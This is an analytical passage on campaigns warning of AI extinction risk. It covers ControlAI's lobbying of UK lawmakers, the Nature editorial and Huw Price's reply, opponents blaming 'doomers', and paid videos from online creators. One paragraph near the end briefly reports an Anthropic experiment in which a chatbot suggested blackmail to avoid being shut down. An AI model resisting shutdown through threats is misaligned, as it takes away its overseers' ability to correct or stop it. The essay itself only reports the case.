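*ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* says the organization's work led to two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. In March 2026, British MPs from three parties proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let the government order data centers or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. It defines an emergency by damage to infrastructure, national security or human life. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who drafted the amendment, has also introduced a bill to prevent superintelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law.

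After more than 100 UK lawmakers had signed the call for regulation, the government's technology department replied that existing rules already covered AI and that its position "has not changed", according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. ControlAI mostly briefs politicians outside the government. lgonza counts at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. If the campaign fails, its framing may matter less than its lack of access to ministers.

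### *Nature*'s objection and Huw Price's reply

Scientists were among the critics of the 2023 warnings. That June, a *Nature* editorial argued that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". It compared such talk to a magician's trick that draws attention away from real problems. It also argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helped technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them.

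Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, answered in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can ignore it. He suggested a standard based on commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per 10 million flights. Price treated this rate as a very rough upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. Even at that limit, a one-in-10-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths.

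On this view, someone who says the danger deserves attention needs only to show that it isn't negligible, while someone who wants to set it aside has to be almost certain that it is. Price argues that *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to be that certain. He also considers the objection that his rule would let any sufficiently terrible story stop any project, however unlikely the story, and answers that many experts think the chance of an AI disaster is far from tiny. His argument therefore depends on their estimates, which Ezra Karger's research suggests can vary enormously with how researchers ask for them.

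Price is persuasive on whether to study the risk, but part of *Nature*'s complaint was about how talk of extinction affects an audience. A person can accept his rule and still think a public campaign should begin with something else. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments directly tested the claim that such talk distracts people from present harms, at least for individual readers.

The editorial is also poor evidence that the warnings turned scientists against regulation. It called for action on present risks and objected to extinction talk partly on the grounds that it would weaken regulation. Hatz and colleagues cite surveys in which AI experts broadly support regulation, so experts who dislike the extinction frame can still favor regulation.

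Experts disagree about the danger itself. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median researcher gave a 5 or 10 percent chance of extinction or a similar outcome. The two findings are compatible if the experts expect the danger later. Neither shows whether the public warnings changed experts' minds, and the ten self-described experts at the Harvard talk are too few to show it either.

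### Opponents who blame "doomers"

By 2026 some opponents of regulation were citing talk of extinction to explain their position. Political groups funded by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures close to Donald Trump called AI safety campaigners "doomers". The groups accused these campaigners of holding back American progress and promoting rules that would favor Anthropic, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April. David Sacks, who had left his White House post and started his own political group, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative view of AI.

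Andrew Ng made a related argument in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, also in 2026. He wrote that "doomsayers" had promoted the extinction argument a couple of years earlier and that "fortunately our community beat it back".

These statements show that extinction talk gave opponents a convenient target, but not that it created the opposition, because people often choose a reason after they have chosen a side. Suppose 100 lawmakers vote against an AI safety bill and 40 of them blame extinction talk. If 35 of the 40 would have voted against it anyway, to please a local employer or to keep taxes and regulation low, the talk changed five votes, though someone counting quotations would attribute 40 to it.

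The opponents named here could have opposed new rules for reasons other than the extinction warnings. AI companies and their investors would bear much of the cost of those rules. In the quotation that Toscano and Stone showed to voters, Sacks argued for cutting red tape so that American companies would win, and that argument is unrelated to extinction. Ng also opposes what he considers exaggerated claims about data centers and layoffs. He would probably have supported the White House plan to override state limits on AI development even if campaigners had never mentioned extinction.

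Better evidence that talk of extinction alienates politicians would be cases where they supported an AI bill, withdrew when extinction became its main justification, and kept supporting similar rules justified on other grounds. A few documented cases would be stronger evidence than many complaints about doomers. Similarly, the signatures of ControlAI's supporters don't prove that the extinction argument convinced them.

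Merve Hickok, who leads the nonprofit Center for AI & Digital Policy, offers another explanation for the division. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money flowing to both camps had polarized the field, so policymakers now either embrace AI safety or push back against it. If she is right, a well-funded campaign about almost any danger from AI could have led to the same split.

### From briefing elites to paying online creators

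For about a decade, wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading universities, think tanks, AI companies and governments to take existential risk seriously. By 2026 some of the groups they supported were trying to reach the public through popular online creators. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week program in California, recruited about a dozen creators. It required 60 percent of their output during the program to be about AI's effects on society, which could mean workplace automation as well as catastrophe.

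ControlAI continued to brief lawmakers while it paid for videos, so the videos added to its lobbying more than they replaced it. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, all the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 had just over 8,000 views in total. One paid collaboration with a creator had 1.6 million, and a sponsored episode of the science program SciShow had 1.8 million.

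The creators gave ControlAI a larger audience, but most of it was the audience they already had. The figures don't show how many viewers watched to the end, believed the message or did anything about it. Hank Green, whose channel ran the sponsored episode, said he leans toward thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us".

Videos can also gain views for the wrong reasons. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, published one about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did badly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views, and the new title may well have caused the jump.

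The nearest evidence of action comes from ControlAI's mailing list, which has more than 200,000 subscribers, about a quarter of them in Britain. lgonza reports that the British subscribers sent over 10,000 emails to politicians and estimates that these brought in five to ten of the campaign's supporters. That is about one signature per 1,000 to 2,000 emails, compared with nearly one per two meetings with politicians who weren't yet supporters. These rates don't compare the two methods fairly, because emails cost ControlAI much less than meetings and may have made some politicians more willing to accept a briefing. It is also unclear how many subscribers came from the videos.

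ControlAI could test the effect of its videos by advertising them in a randomly chosen half of Britain's parliamentary constituencies, then comparing how many people contacted their MP and how many MPs signed in each half.
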